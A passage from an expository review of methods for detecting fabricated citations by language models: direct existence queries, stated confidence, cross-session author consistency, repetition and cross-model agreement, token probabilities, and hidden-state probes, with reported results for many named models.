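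Kim and colleagues kept 341 of the references to journal articles: 172 valid ones, 139 to works that don't exist, and 30 to real works with a wrong title, authors or journal. All the real works were published before the training cutoffs of the four models they tested.

| Model | Fabricated works caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.4% | 28.5% |
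| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 86.0% |

Claude Sonnet's result is the strongest evidence here that asking a model directly can work. The test was whether a work exists, with no disputed cases such as a real paper listed under the wrong conference, and a model produced the fabrications without being asked to make anything up. The percentages leave out 15 of the 341 references, which Claude Sonnet declined to judge, but these are too few to change the result much.

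Still, Claude Sonnet was judging references generated by other models, and those models were old. Fabrications by GPT-3.5 may be cruder than those of current models. Claude Sonnet caught 94% of the faulty references from GPT-3.5 but 58% of those from GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 fabricated fewer works and more often gave a real paper the wrong authors.

Models most often miss swapped authors and near-miss titles, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". Across the models in HALLMARK's main test, the median detection rate was 52% for swapped authors and 67% for near-miss titles, compared with at least 81% for every other main type of fault. To catch these errors, a model has to remember the exact title or who wrote the paper, and the swapped-in names belong to real researchers. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of the swapped authors and 58% of the near-miss titles, while Claude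 Opus 4.7 caught 94% of the swapped authors. On the ChatGPT references, which come from many fields, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.1 caught no more than a quarter of the swapped authors, although there were only 12 such cases.

These misses matter to an editor who wants an accurate bibliography, but they matter less here because the works exist. Some of HALLMARK's near-miss titles differ from the real ones only in a hyphen, a missing "a" or "the", or British instead of American spelling. A model that accepts such a title has arguably given the right answer, and Agrawal and colleagues' annotators would also have accepted at least some of these titles.

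### Wording and silent updates

Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt with four models on 150 entries. Changing the wording alone moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' ranking by this rate barely changed (the average rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings). A test with one prompt can therefore show which of two models flags fewer real papers, but the rate itself partly depends on the prompt.

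This is unsurprising if the verdict comes from applying a cut-off to some internal level of doubt. Researchers who have a numerical score choose the cut-off themselves, but with a yes-or-no question the wording helps set it, and the user doesn't know where it lies. HALLMARK's prompt describes 14 ways a reference can be faulty, which may make models more likely to reject one, while the bare question used in 2023 describes none. This difference in wording may partly explain why the typical failure in 2023 was to accept a plausible title, while many models in HALLMARK reject real papers.

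Results may change over time even with the same prompt. Kim and colleagues tested the two Claude models in May 2026 and again in September, under the same model names. Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, but its false-positive rate more than doubled, from 7.2% to 15.4%. The September version distinguishes real from fabricated references somewhat better, but it also flags more references overall. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to drift in the hosted service they used to access the models.

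### Papers too new for the model to know

A model can't remember a paper that appeared after its training cutoff, so if it treats every unfamiliar paper as fabricated, it will reject the newest literature. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 faulty entries. As noted earlier, the false-positive rate of GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024, rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 14.6% to 76.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 10.0% to 59.5%.

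The models also caught more of the faulty entries in the newer set, but mainly because they flagged more entries overall. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7% to 95.8%, which on its own looks like an improvement, but the gap between that rate and the rate at which it flagged correct entries fell from about 43 points to 20.

The cutoff date explains only part of this. Qwen3-235B has a cutoff of June 2025, later than many of the test papers, and it still flagged 80.9% of the real ones. A paper published shortly before the cutoff has had little time to appear in other bibliographies and on other websites, so it may have been in the training data only once or twice, and the model may not have retained it.

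Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged older and newer papers at nearly the same rates. In the May run, Claude Opus flagged 7.2% of the older papers and 7.3% of the newer ones, and Claude Sonnet flagged 12.7% and 12.0%. Their cutoffs are among the latest in the group, so they may have seen the newer papers in training. Or they may have learned not to treat unfamiliarity as proof of fabrication. Kim and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two explanations, although a test of whether Claude Opus could name the authors from a title points towards the second. Models reminded of their cutoff in the prompt flagged fewer recent papers, but mostly because they declined to judge.

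Treating recent references as more likely to be fabricated can help a model check references it generated itself. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate references, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. But the same rule can lead a model to misjudge bibliographies compiled by people, where a recent year mostly shows that the author keeps up with the field.

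### Stated confidence

Asking a model the same question ten times can show how sure it is, but asking once and having it state its confidence as a number takes fewer queries. Kim and colleagues collected a stated confidence with each verdict. Its calibration varied greatly between models, with an error of 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.052 for Claude Opus 4.7, but 0.190 for GPT-5.1 and 0.297 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

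Gemini's figure shows that a model can have few false positives and still be poorly calibrated. About 69% of Gemini's verdicts were right, so if it had been completely certain of every verdict, its error would have been about 0.31. Its actual error was barely lower. Gemini rarely flags a real paper as faulty, but it accepts about half of the faulty entries, and its stated confidence does little to identify these mistakes.

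Confidence scores from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B were almost useless for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Both models had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. On average, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.001 more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones, and Qwen3-235B was 0.008 more confident. The small Qwen models that flagged nearly every entry also had a median confidence of 0.95.

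When a model's stated confidence is informative, a user can check its least confident verdicts by hand. Kim and colleagues calculated the effect of removing the least confident tenth. The false-positive rate on the remaining entries fell from about 16% to 10 to 12% for the two Claude models but stayed at 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Using stated confidence to rank the entries from least to most suspect gave an AUC of 0.927 for Claude Sonnet, 0.903 for Claude Opus and 0.609 for DeepSeek. These values are not comparable with GPT-4's 0.887 from 2023, because GPT-4 was judging its own titles and these models were mostly judging altered entries.

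A model can also state its confidence when it first gives a reference. Alrajeh studied this in July 2026, with legal provisions instead of papers. The study used 120 questions about the European Union's and Saudi Arabia's data-protection laws (the GDPR and the Personal Data Protection Law), most of them about which article governed a given matter. For some questions the correct answer was that no such article existed, and the models could always give that answer or say that they were unsure. Alrajeh planned to put every question to three models in English and Arabic, for a total of 720 responses, but limits on free access reduced this to 372.

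When asked to name an article that did exist, the models were right 94 to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7 to 40% for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference. Of the 90 answers that Alrajeh counted as fabricated, 82 concerned the Saudi law. Many of these named an existing article that contains something else, so they are closer to references with errors than to references to works that don't exist.

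The fabricated answers had a mean stated confidence of 0.91, and the correct answers 0.95. That gap is too small for any cut-off to be much use. Rejecting every answer with a confidence below 0.8, for example, would have stopped only 8 of the 90 fabricated answers.

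## Checking whether the model gives the same answer in separate sessions

A model's stated confidence is only useful if the model describes its own uncertainty well. Indirect queries instead measure that uncertainty by how much the model's answers vary between sessions.

Agrawal and colleagues borrowed the idea from investigative interviewing, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open-ended questions. Two people who saw nothing will probably give different answers if asked what the suspect was holding, but both may say yes if asked whether the suspect had a gun in the right hand.

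If a model gives the same answer to "Does this paper exist?" in two sessions, that is weak evidence that it knows the paper. A model that doesn't recognize the title but still answers "yes" 90% of the time will give matching answers 82% of the time. Guesses are much less likely to match when the question is "Who wrote it?", because it has a huge number of possible answers.

The analogy is imperfect because detectives compare accounts from different people, while the sessions all use the same model. Any biases the model has will appear in every session, so the answers are not independent.

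### From three answers to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model in three new sessions who wrote the work, and tell it to list only the names.
2. Show the same model two of the lists and ask it to rate their overlap from 0 to 100, ignoring small differences such as middle initials. Repeat this for the other two pairs.
3. Average the three ratings.
4. Flag the title as fabricated if the average falls below a chosen threshold.

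Agrawal and colleagues first tried using text-matching software to compare the names, but found it inaccurate. An answer that doesn't list authors, such as a message that the model couldn't find the work, gets an overlap of 0. This makes sense for invented titles, but it penalizes a model for answering "I don't know" about a real one.

Here are two examples with made-up names:

| Session | Title A | Title B |
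|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elena Marsh, Tobias Kerr | Anna Weber, Paul Singh |
| 2 | Elena Marsh, Tobias Kerr | Anna Weber, Tomas Novak |
| 3 | E. R. Marsh, Tobias Kerr | Li Zhang, Omar Haddad |

For title A, the model might rate the match between the first two lists 100 and the match between each of them and the third 95, because of the initials in the third. The average is 97. For title B, the first two lists share one of their two names, so their rating is 50. The third list has nothing in common with either, so the other two ratings are 0 and the average is 17. With a threshold of 50, the check would accept A and flag B.

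### Why memory repeats and guesses scatter

Suppose a model gives each possible author list with some probability, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that two sessions give the same list is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the model has memorized a book's authors and gives them correctly 95% of the time, two sessions agree at least 90% of the time. If it has no memory of the title and picks evenly among 20 plausible author lists, they agree 5% of the time. The agreement rate depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which list is correct, and memory of a real work is one thing that can concentrate them.

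Three sessions give a rough estimate of this chance. Suppose the model names a real paper's authors correctly half the time and otherwise makes up a different list each time. The paper will score 0 half the time because no two sessions will agree. It will score 33 about 38% of the time and 100 about 12% of the time. More sessions would make the score steadier, but ten sessions produce 45 pairs to compare instead of three.

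The method also requires random sampling. If the software always picks the most probable next word, every session should give the same answer and even an invented title will score 100. Agrawal and colleagues therefore set the temperature (which controls randomness) to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Results from 2023

For GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUC of 0.878, about the same as the best direct query. It did better than any direct query for ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and the older GPT-3. It was of little use for the two smaller Llama models, especially the 7-billion-parameter one. A small model may have memorized so few authors that its answers vary for real and invented titles alike.

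Agrawal and colleagues also averaged the three direct scores and then averaged the result with the indirect score. This combination had the highest AUC for all six models. The two kinds of question lead to somewhat different mistakes. An invented survey with a plausible title may get "yes" every time but a different set of authors in each session, which gives it a middling combined score, below that of a famous book. A real paper whose authors the model can't reproduce can get the same score for the same reasons, so averaging can't separate the two.

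The false discovery rates showed much the same pattern. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect query gave a clearly lower rate than the direct queries when the same share of references was kept. For GPT-4, both kinds of query gave similarly low rates. The combined score did best for every model.

Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores of 30 fabricated and 30 real titles, chosen at random, for each of two models. With a threshold of 50, the check would have done as follows:

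| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated titles flagged | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Real titles flagged | 9 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Real titles that scored 0 | 2 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

If these rates held for all 1,000 titles from each model, the filter would keep about 42% of GPT-4's titles, and 11% of those would be fabricated. It would keep about 25% of ChatGPT's titles, and 8% of those would be fabricated. The samples are small, and at least one label looks wrong. GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" is labeled fabricated, but a manual search found a work with exactly that title. The check gave it 0, which may be a false alarm rather than a correct detection.

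Checking one title takes six requests to the model, three to list the authors and three to compare the lists. Generating 1,000 titles with GPT-4 and running every direct and indirect check on them cost about $74, or 7 cents a title. A Bing search cost 2.5 cents. The whole experiment cost $412, including the searches but not the Llama models, which ran on a machine with eight graphics processors. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "impractically expensive" and accept that a catalogue would be more accurate for anyone who only wants to find fabrications.

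### Invented titles that always get the same authors

GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions, it gave the authors as Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", it named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of its three answers.

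In such cases the model is drawing on a real book, but a different one. The indirect query tests whether the model gives the same authors for a title each time, which isn't quite the same as whether the title exists. One could also argue that GPT-4 gave the wrong title for Hillier and Lieberman's book rather than inventing a new book.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1, a newer model, generate 100 computer science references and found that it too could confuse even highly cited works when their titles and authors overlapped. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on a strong association, such as giving "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, are the hardest to detect. A model may remember a famous book easily, but it is also prone to inventing titles that resemble it.

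Models sometimes give consistent authors for an invented title that has no obvious real counterpart. GPT-4's "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 78, although a manual search found no similar title. Perhaps so few people write about the subject that the same names come up each time.

A model could also give the same answer about a fabricated reference in every session because the reference has spread through the literature. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cited an article by "Zhao et al." on detecting malicious hardware. Several other papers cite the same article, but it isn't in the journal's archives or any major database. A model trained on those papers might well name Zhao in every session.

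Some evidence suggests that when models fabricate a reference, they usually invent a new one rather than repeat a published fabrication. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked them to supply it. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a known fabrication. The models' references for these 50 passages bore little resemblance to the published ones, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

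### Real works whose authors the model doesn't know

The opposite error occurs when a model recognizes or generates a real title but can't name its authors. For example, ChatGPT listed the real *Handbook of Imaging Materials*, but the author lists it gave in separate sessions had no names in common. Agrawal and colleagues consider this error less serious, since the user loses a good reference instead of gaining a false one.

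Language models may very often name the wrong authors for obscure papers. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers from eight scientific fields and asked who wrote them. They combined the true and generated author lists for each paper and measured error as the share of distinct names that appeared in only one list. For papers with at most two citations, this error rate was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

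Papers with so few citations made up 37% of the 1.92 million from which the researchers drew their sample, so a check based on authors would probably flag many real references in an ordinary bibliography. It would probably flag fewer in a list that a model wrote, because models favour famous works.

Zhong and colleagues measured whether the answers were right but not whether they were the same each time, and a model could repeat the same wrong names. The models also had to give names, with no option to say they didn't know. Still, guessed answers are likely to vary.

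GPT-4o may remember more about these papers than its answers show. When it had to choose the right author list from four, with the wrong ones taken from papers in the same field, it scored 79% for papers with at most two citations, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The score dropped when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model fails to name the authors mainly because it can't retrieve what it remembers. Some of the score could also come from knowing who works on which subject rather than remembering the particular paper. Multiple choice is of little help for checking an unfamiliar title, because whoever writes the options must already know the real authors.

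Partial memory also leads models to invent authors for real papers. Topaz and colleagues found that when the model named a real paper and supplied a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the rest, the first author was usually correct and the others were invented. Zhong and colleagues also found that models add names to short author lists. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

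If a model correctly names the first of a real paper's three authors but invents different names for the other two in each session, the overlap is about 33% and a threshold of 50% flags the paper as fabricated. Comparing only the first authors would avoid this, but it would also let more invented titles pass when one famous name, such as Tukey, is the obvious guess.

Models differ in how often they give the correct authors for a real paper. Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers with working identifiers in 78% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 77%. But Opus gave the correct authors for those papers 79% of the time, and Sonnet only 29%. An indirect query about authors could therefore work much better for one model than for the other.

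Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or venue, but note that the same paper often appears as a preprint, at a workshop and in a journal, in different years. The evidence on how well models remember these details is mixed. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors best, recalled venues only for papers with many more citations, and barely learned years. But in the references Topaz and colleagues examined, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%. Those references all had working identifiers, so they were probably the papers the models remembered best.

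Even if models remember journals well, asking for the journal may be a poor test. A model can guess that a cardiology paper appeared in a leading cardiology journal and repeat that guess in every session. A good indirect query is about a detail the model would know for a real work but could not easily guess for a fabricated one.

### Asking for the whole list again

A simpler check is to repeat the original request and see which references reappear. Naser gave each request for references to ten models, three times per model. References that a model gave in two or more of the three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave in only one.

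"Real" here means a close match in a database, but many of the references without one were probably real works too. Naser's match scores and another model's web checks together suggest that six in ten of the unmatched references in the whole collection were real. If that rate applies equally to references that appeared once and those that were repeated, about 29% of the first group and 4 or 5% of the second were fabricated. The 29% may still be too high, because a model may garble a real title differently in each run, which would put more real works with errors among the references that appear only once.

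Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when 13 models generated references on 40 computer science topics. They collected about 120 references for each combination of topic and settings, in four to twelve runs, and calculated

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references)

If a model gave the same 30 titles in each of four runs, there would be 30 different titles among 120 references and the stability would be 0.75. If no title ever came back, it would be 0. These are some of the results, with the share of each model's references that were invalid:

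| Model | Invalid references | Stability of valid references | Stability of invalid references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 0.577 | 0.226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 0.571 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 0.512 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 0.552 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 0.191 | 0.007 |

GPT-5 produced a valid title about twice on average but hardly ever repeated an invalid one. Phi-4 rarely repeated even its valid references, so a filter based on repetition would discard most of them.

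The four models with the fewest invalid references also repeated their invalid references most. Checking for repetition may therefore become less useful as models improve. Perhaps better models mostly stop making random errors, leaving the errors they make every time. Another possible explanation is that some of the references counted as invalid are real works that the software failed to match. These would tend to recur, and they make up a larger share of the invalid references when a model has few. Half of the runs also had web search switched on, which could make some references recur for reasons unrelated to memory.

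Real works are more likely to fail a test that asks the model for a new list than one that asks who wrote each work. If a hundred good books exist on a topic and the model lists five, the next list may contain five others, all real. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the references that reappeared most often were famous works, such as the papers that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing medical images, and NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs. A user who keeps only the repeated references may get a reliable list of works they already know. Asking who wrote a work avoids this problem because the title stays fixed, and it can also be used to check references from another source.

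### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Both checks are special cases of more general methods. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) has a model answer the same prompt several times and checks whether the later answers support each sentence of the first. The researchers tested it on passages that GPT-3 had written about people. Naser's repetition check does much the same with references, treating each one as a claim and checking whether the other runs repeat it.

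Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, starts by grouping a model's answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of answers in one group. With three answers, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.64 if only two agree and 1.10 if all differ. Semantic entropy would miss some of the information that the overlap ratings capture if it were applied directly to author lists. Two lists that share one of two names would normally go into different groups, just as two lists with no names in common would.

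These methods share the weakness shown by the Hillier and Lieberman case. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that comparing samples takes a lot of computation and may miss a fabrication that appears in every sample. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, write that these methods also have trouble with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on how the researcher varies the prompts and samples the answers.

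### Agreement between different models

Naser also compared references across models. Titles that only one of the ten models gave were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for those from three or more. Someone who wants to avoid fabricated references could reasonably use agreement between models as a filter, though the models are not fully independent. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, for example, shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15 to 25%.

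Agreement between models doesn't show whether the model that wrote a reference could have recognized it as real on its own. If three models give the same title, it probably appeared in the training data of all three. A model might also be the only one to have memorized an obscure paper, and comparing it with other models would then make a real reference look fabricated.

Agreement across sessions of one model is better evidence because it depends only on that model. But no session contains the answers from the others, so disagreement becomes visible only after the researcher's software collects the answers and has the model compare them. A model could give different authors every time even if nothing in any single session indicated that its answer was a guess.

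## Reading the model's hidden states for signs of fabrication

Researchers can look for signs of guessing within a single answer if the model is open, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. They run the model on their own computers and record the probability it gave each word and the hidden states it computed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private, so nearly all of this research uses open models such as Llama and Qwen.

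### The probability of each word

A model that is making up a title might give low probabilities to the words it writes. The probability of the whole title is the product of the probabilities of its words, but this penalizes long titles. Suppose a model recalls a real title of twelve words and gives each word a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.28. An invented title of four words, each with a probability of 0.75, gets 0.32 and so looks slightly more reliable. Researchers therefore usually take an average:

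score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words. The real title now scores 0.11 and the invented one 0.29, which makes the invented one more suspect. Perplexity, a common measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, is e raised to this score, so it ranks texts in the same order.

Averaging corrects for length but not for how common the wording is. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) report in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that Meta's open model OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates". They suggest that the first sentence probably appears several times in the training data. An invented title made of stock phrases, such as "Introduction to" and "Principles and Applications", could score well for much the same reason.

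Another problem with titles is that a model that can name twenty good books on a subject may split the probability among their first words, leaving each word with a low probability. Authors' names should be more informative, since a real title has only one correct list of authors.

Word probabilities work best on short answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured entropy, here the spread of a model's probabilities over the possible next words. On trivia questions, entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUC of 0.938, slightly better than a probe (0.918). But for detecting made-up names, dates and citations in long answers, the AUC was 0.742 for entropy and 0.854 for the probe. A long answer can continue in many ways, so much of the spread probably reflects different ways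 to phrase the same thing. Models also tend to stay confident when they are wrong, as Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) note in *HIDE and Seek*.

### Probes for truth

Hidden states contain far more information than the probability of one word. Each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B represents each word by 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

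probability of "false" = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, and σ converts any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best separate labelled examples, without changing the language model.

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network in place of this formula. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", then trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When asked directly whether the statements were true, OPT was right about 54% of the time, and a classifier that saw only the text did no better. Most of the false statements were true ones with a detail swapped, so their wording offered few clues.

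The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, which are closer to a model's own references. Its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the cut-off. GPT-4 got 84% right by reading the same sentences. Evidently, a larger model that knows more facts can judge a small model's text better than a probe inside the small model can.

A truth probe might only detect whether a statement is probable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama 2 with statements whose probability does not match their truth. For example, the country the model is most likely to put after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. On some of these sets, a probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. But in the two larger models, probes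 trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Those two topics seem to share little apart from truth, although Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Other probes have generalized less well. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's probes lost about 20% of their accuracy when a later study tested them on changes as simple as adding "not". The small size of some models may be part of the reason. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes failed to generalize to negated statements on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

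Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions. Probes trained on any one of three general-knowledge sets also worked on the other two, while those trained on arithmetic or biology mostly worked only on their own subject. Training on six sets at once didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, but six may be too few. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites an earlier result that probes trained on one dataset lose about 25% of their accuracy on others, while those trained on more than forty carry over well. The paper itself proposes that models have some truth signals that apply widely and others that apply only within one domain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that how well a probe carries over also varies with the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task.

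Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that needs no training. It measures how strongly the hidden states of an answer depend on those of the question, on the theory that this dependence weakens when a model makes something up. On question-answering tests, its AUC was on average about 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best rival method that also needs neither training nor repeated answers. Fabricated references could well defeat this approach, because an invented title such as "A Survey of X" still closely fits a request for papers on X.

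Anyone who wants a probe for references would therefore do best to train it on references.

### One probe for each field

Chen and colleagues did this with references from Qwen2.5-32B, which produced the most fully correct references of the nine models they tested. Their labels for each field came from a scholarly database and, in doubtful cases, from a language model with web search. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels. The probing experiment then had four steps:

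1. Put tags around the title, authors, venue, year and identifier (DOI) of each reference.
2. Feed the tagged text back to Qwen and record the hidden states for every token (a word or part of a word) in each field.
3. Give each token the label of its field, so that every token of a wrong title counts as wrong.
4. Train a separate linear probe for each field at each layer on 80% of the topics, and test it on the rest, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

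All five fields gave AUCs well above chance:

| Field | AUC | Best of the 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.892 at layer 8, rising to 0.935 | 46 |
| Title | rises to 0.888 | 64 |
| DOI | about 0.88 at most layers | 48 |
| Venue | about 0.82 at most layers | 4 |
| Year | 0.830 at layer 2, falling to 0.790 | 2 |

The title probe is the most direct test of whether a work exists. High AUCs for the other fields could simply mean that those probes detect errors in references to real works. The AUCs are also for single tokens, so a user would have to combine token scores to judge a whole title.

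Chen and colleagues next tried each probe on the other fields. The probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, hardly better than guessing. For example, a probe that could detect wrong authors was almost useless for detecting wrong titles. They concluded that Qwen encodes errors in each field separately and went on to look for individual neurons tied to each field.

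This result counts against the idea that the model has one internal mark for "this reference is invented". If the probes were reading such a mark, a probe trained on authors should also have worked on titles, especially since an invented work usually has every field wrong. But a shared mark could still exist. A probe uses whatever best separates its training examples, and for authors that may be something specific to names, even if a weaker signal common to all fields is also present. Training one probe on several fields and testing it on another would be a fairer test. The separation between fields also seems to depend on the model, since probes for Mistral Small 24B transferred noticeably better.

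### What the probes may be reading

A probe can pass every test on data like its training data and still measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a case where two properties always occurred together in training, so more tests on similar data could not show which one the probe had learned. The remedy is to include test cases that have one property without the other. For references, these could be obscure real papers with odd titles, or invented papers with typical ones.

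Wording is one rival explanation, and the early layers give it some support. After two layers, the model has done little processing, so a hidden state mostly reflects the token itself and its neighbours. The year probe did best at layer 2, so it may simply have learned that some years are wrong more often than others, as recent years were in Xu and colleagues' tests. The author probe improved in the middle layers, which fits the idea that the model looks up what it remembers about the names. But its lowest score, at layer 8, was already 0.892, nine-tenths of the way from chance to its peak. Some memory of famous names could be present that early, so wording may not account for all of that score.

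A classifier trained on the text alone would help separate the two, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. Naser's text-only classifier reached 0.876, close to the title probe's best result, but it used other models' references and looser labels.

The subject of the paper could also help a probe. Qwen's accuracy on titles varied from almost 0% on some of the 50 topics to over 90% on others. Even if the training and test sets share no topics, a probe can learn that titles in one branch of computer science are usually right and those in another usually wrong. With only ten topics in the test set, such a pattern could have a large effect on the score. Comparing right and wrong titles on the same topic would remove this effect.

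The probes also provide little evidence about what the model could detect before it wrote a reference. Chen and colleagues ask whether errors are visible in the hidden states before the model produces any output, but they probe the model as it processes a reference it has already written. Language models read from left to right, so later tokens don't affect the state at each token, but that state is still computed after the model has read the token, and without the original request or the rest of the list. A direct test would probe the model just before it begins a title, with the original conversation in place.

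If a probe does read memory, it may detect whether the model is recalling something, which is not quite the same as whether the reference is real. Cheang and colleagues interpret the difference between errors from association and errors from ignorance, described earlier, in this way. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer drew on what the model associated with the name. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct answers.

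Errors from associations are also more common for well-known subjects. They made up about 1% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and about 29% for those with the most. If the same is true of references, GPT-4's invented variant of Hillier and Lieberman's textbook might also produce hidden states that resemble those of a real memory.

### Detecting fabrications while the model writes

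Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They collected long answers to thousands of questions, including some that asked for citations and some about court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out names, dates, citations and similar details in the answers and looked for evidence of each. The researchers counted a detail as fabricated if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence for it.

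These labels contain a fair number of errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they hadn't changed. Counting "too little evidence" as fabricated may also mislabel obscure real papers, which could inflate a probe's score.

The researchers tested two kinds of probe. One is linear and leaves the model as it is. The other also trains small additions to the model's own parameters, called LoRA adapters, to make fabrications easier to detect. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

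| Method | AUC, long answers | Fabrications caught in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate | AUC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 30% | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 30% | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.948 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 72% | 0.983 |

The linear probe is the better evidence about what a model knows, because the adapters may partly create the signal they help to read. The probe's lead over semantic entropy suggests that hidden states contain information that comparing several answers misses. If used to filter 100 real and 100 fabricated references, a probe with these rates would let 35 fabricated ones through and reject 10 real ones.

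That calculation assumes that fabricated citations are about as easy to detect as fabricated names and dates, which these pooled figures don't show. References that give the wrong authors for a real work would probably be harder to detect. Obeso and colleagues note that their method works poorly when the error is in the relation between two real things, since neither is fabricated by itself.

The probe runs while the model writes, but it may not detect a fabrication before the model has finished writing it. Obeso and colleagues judge each name or citation by the highest score the probe gives any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and the probe gets full credit for reacting there. A probe that reacted only to the last word of an invented title would therefore do as well as one that reacted to the first. To show an early signal, researchers would have to report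 the probe's accuracy after one word of the title, after two, and so on.

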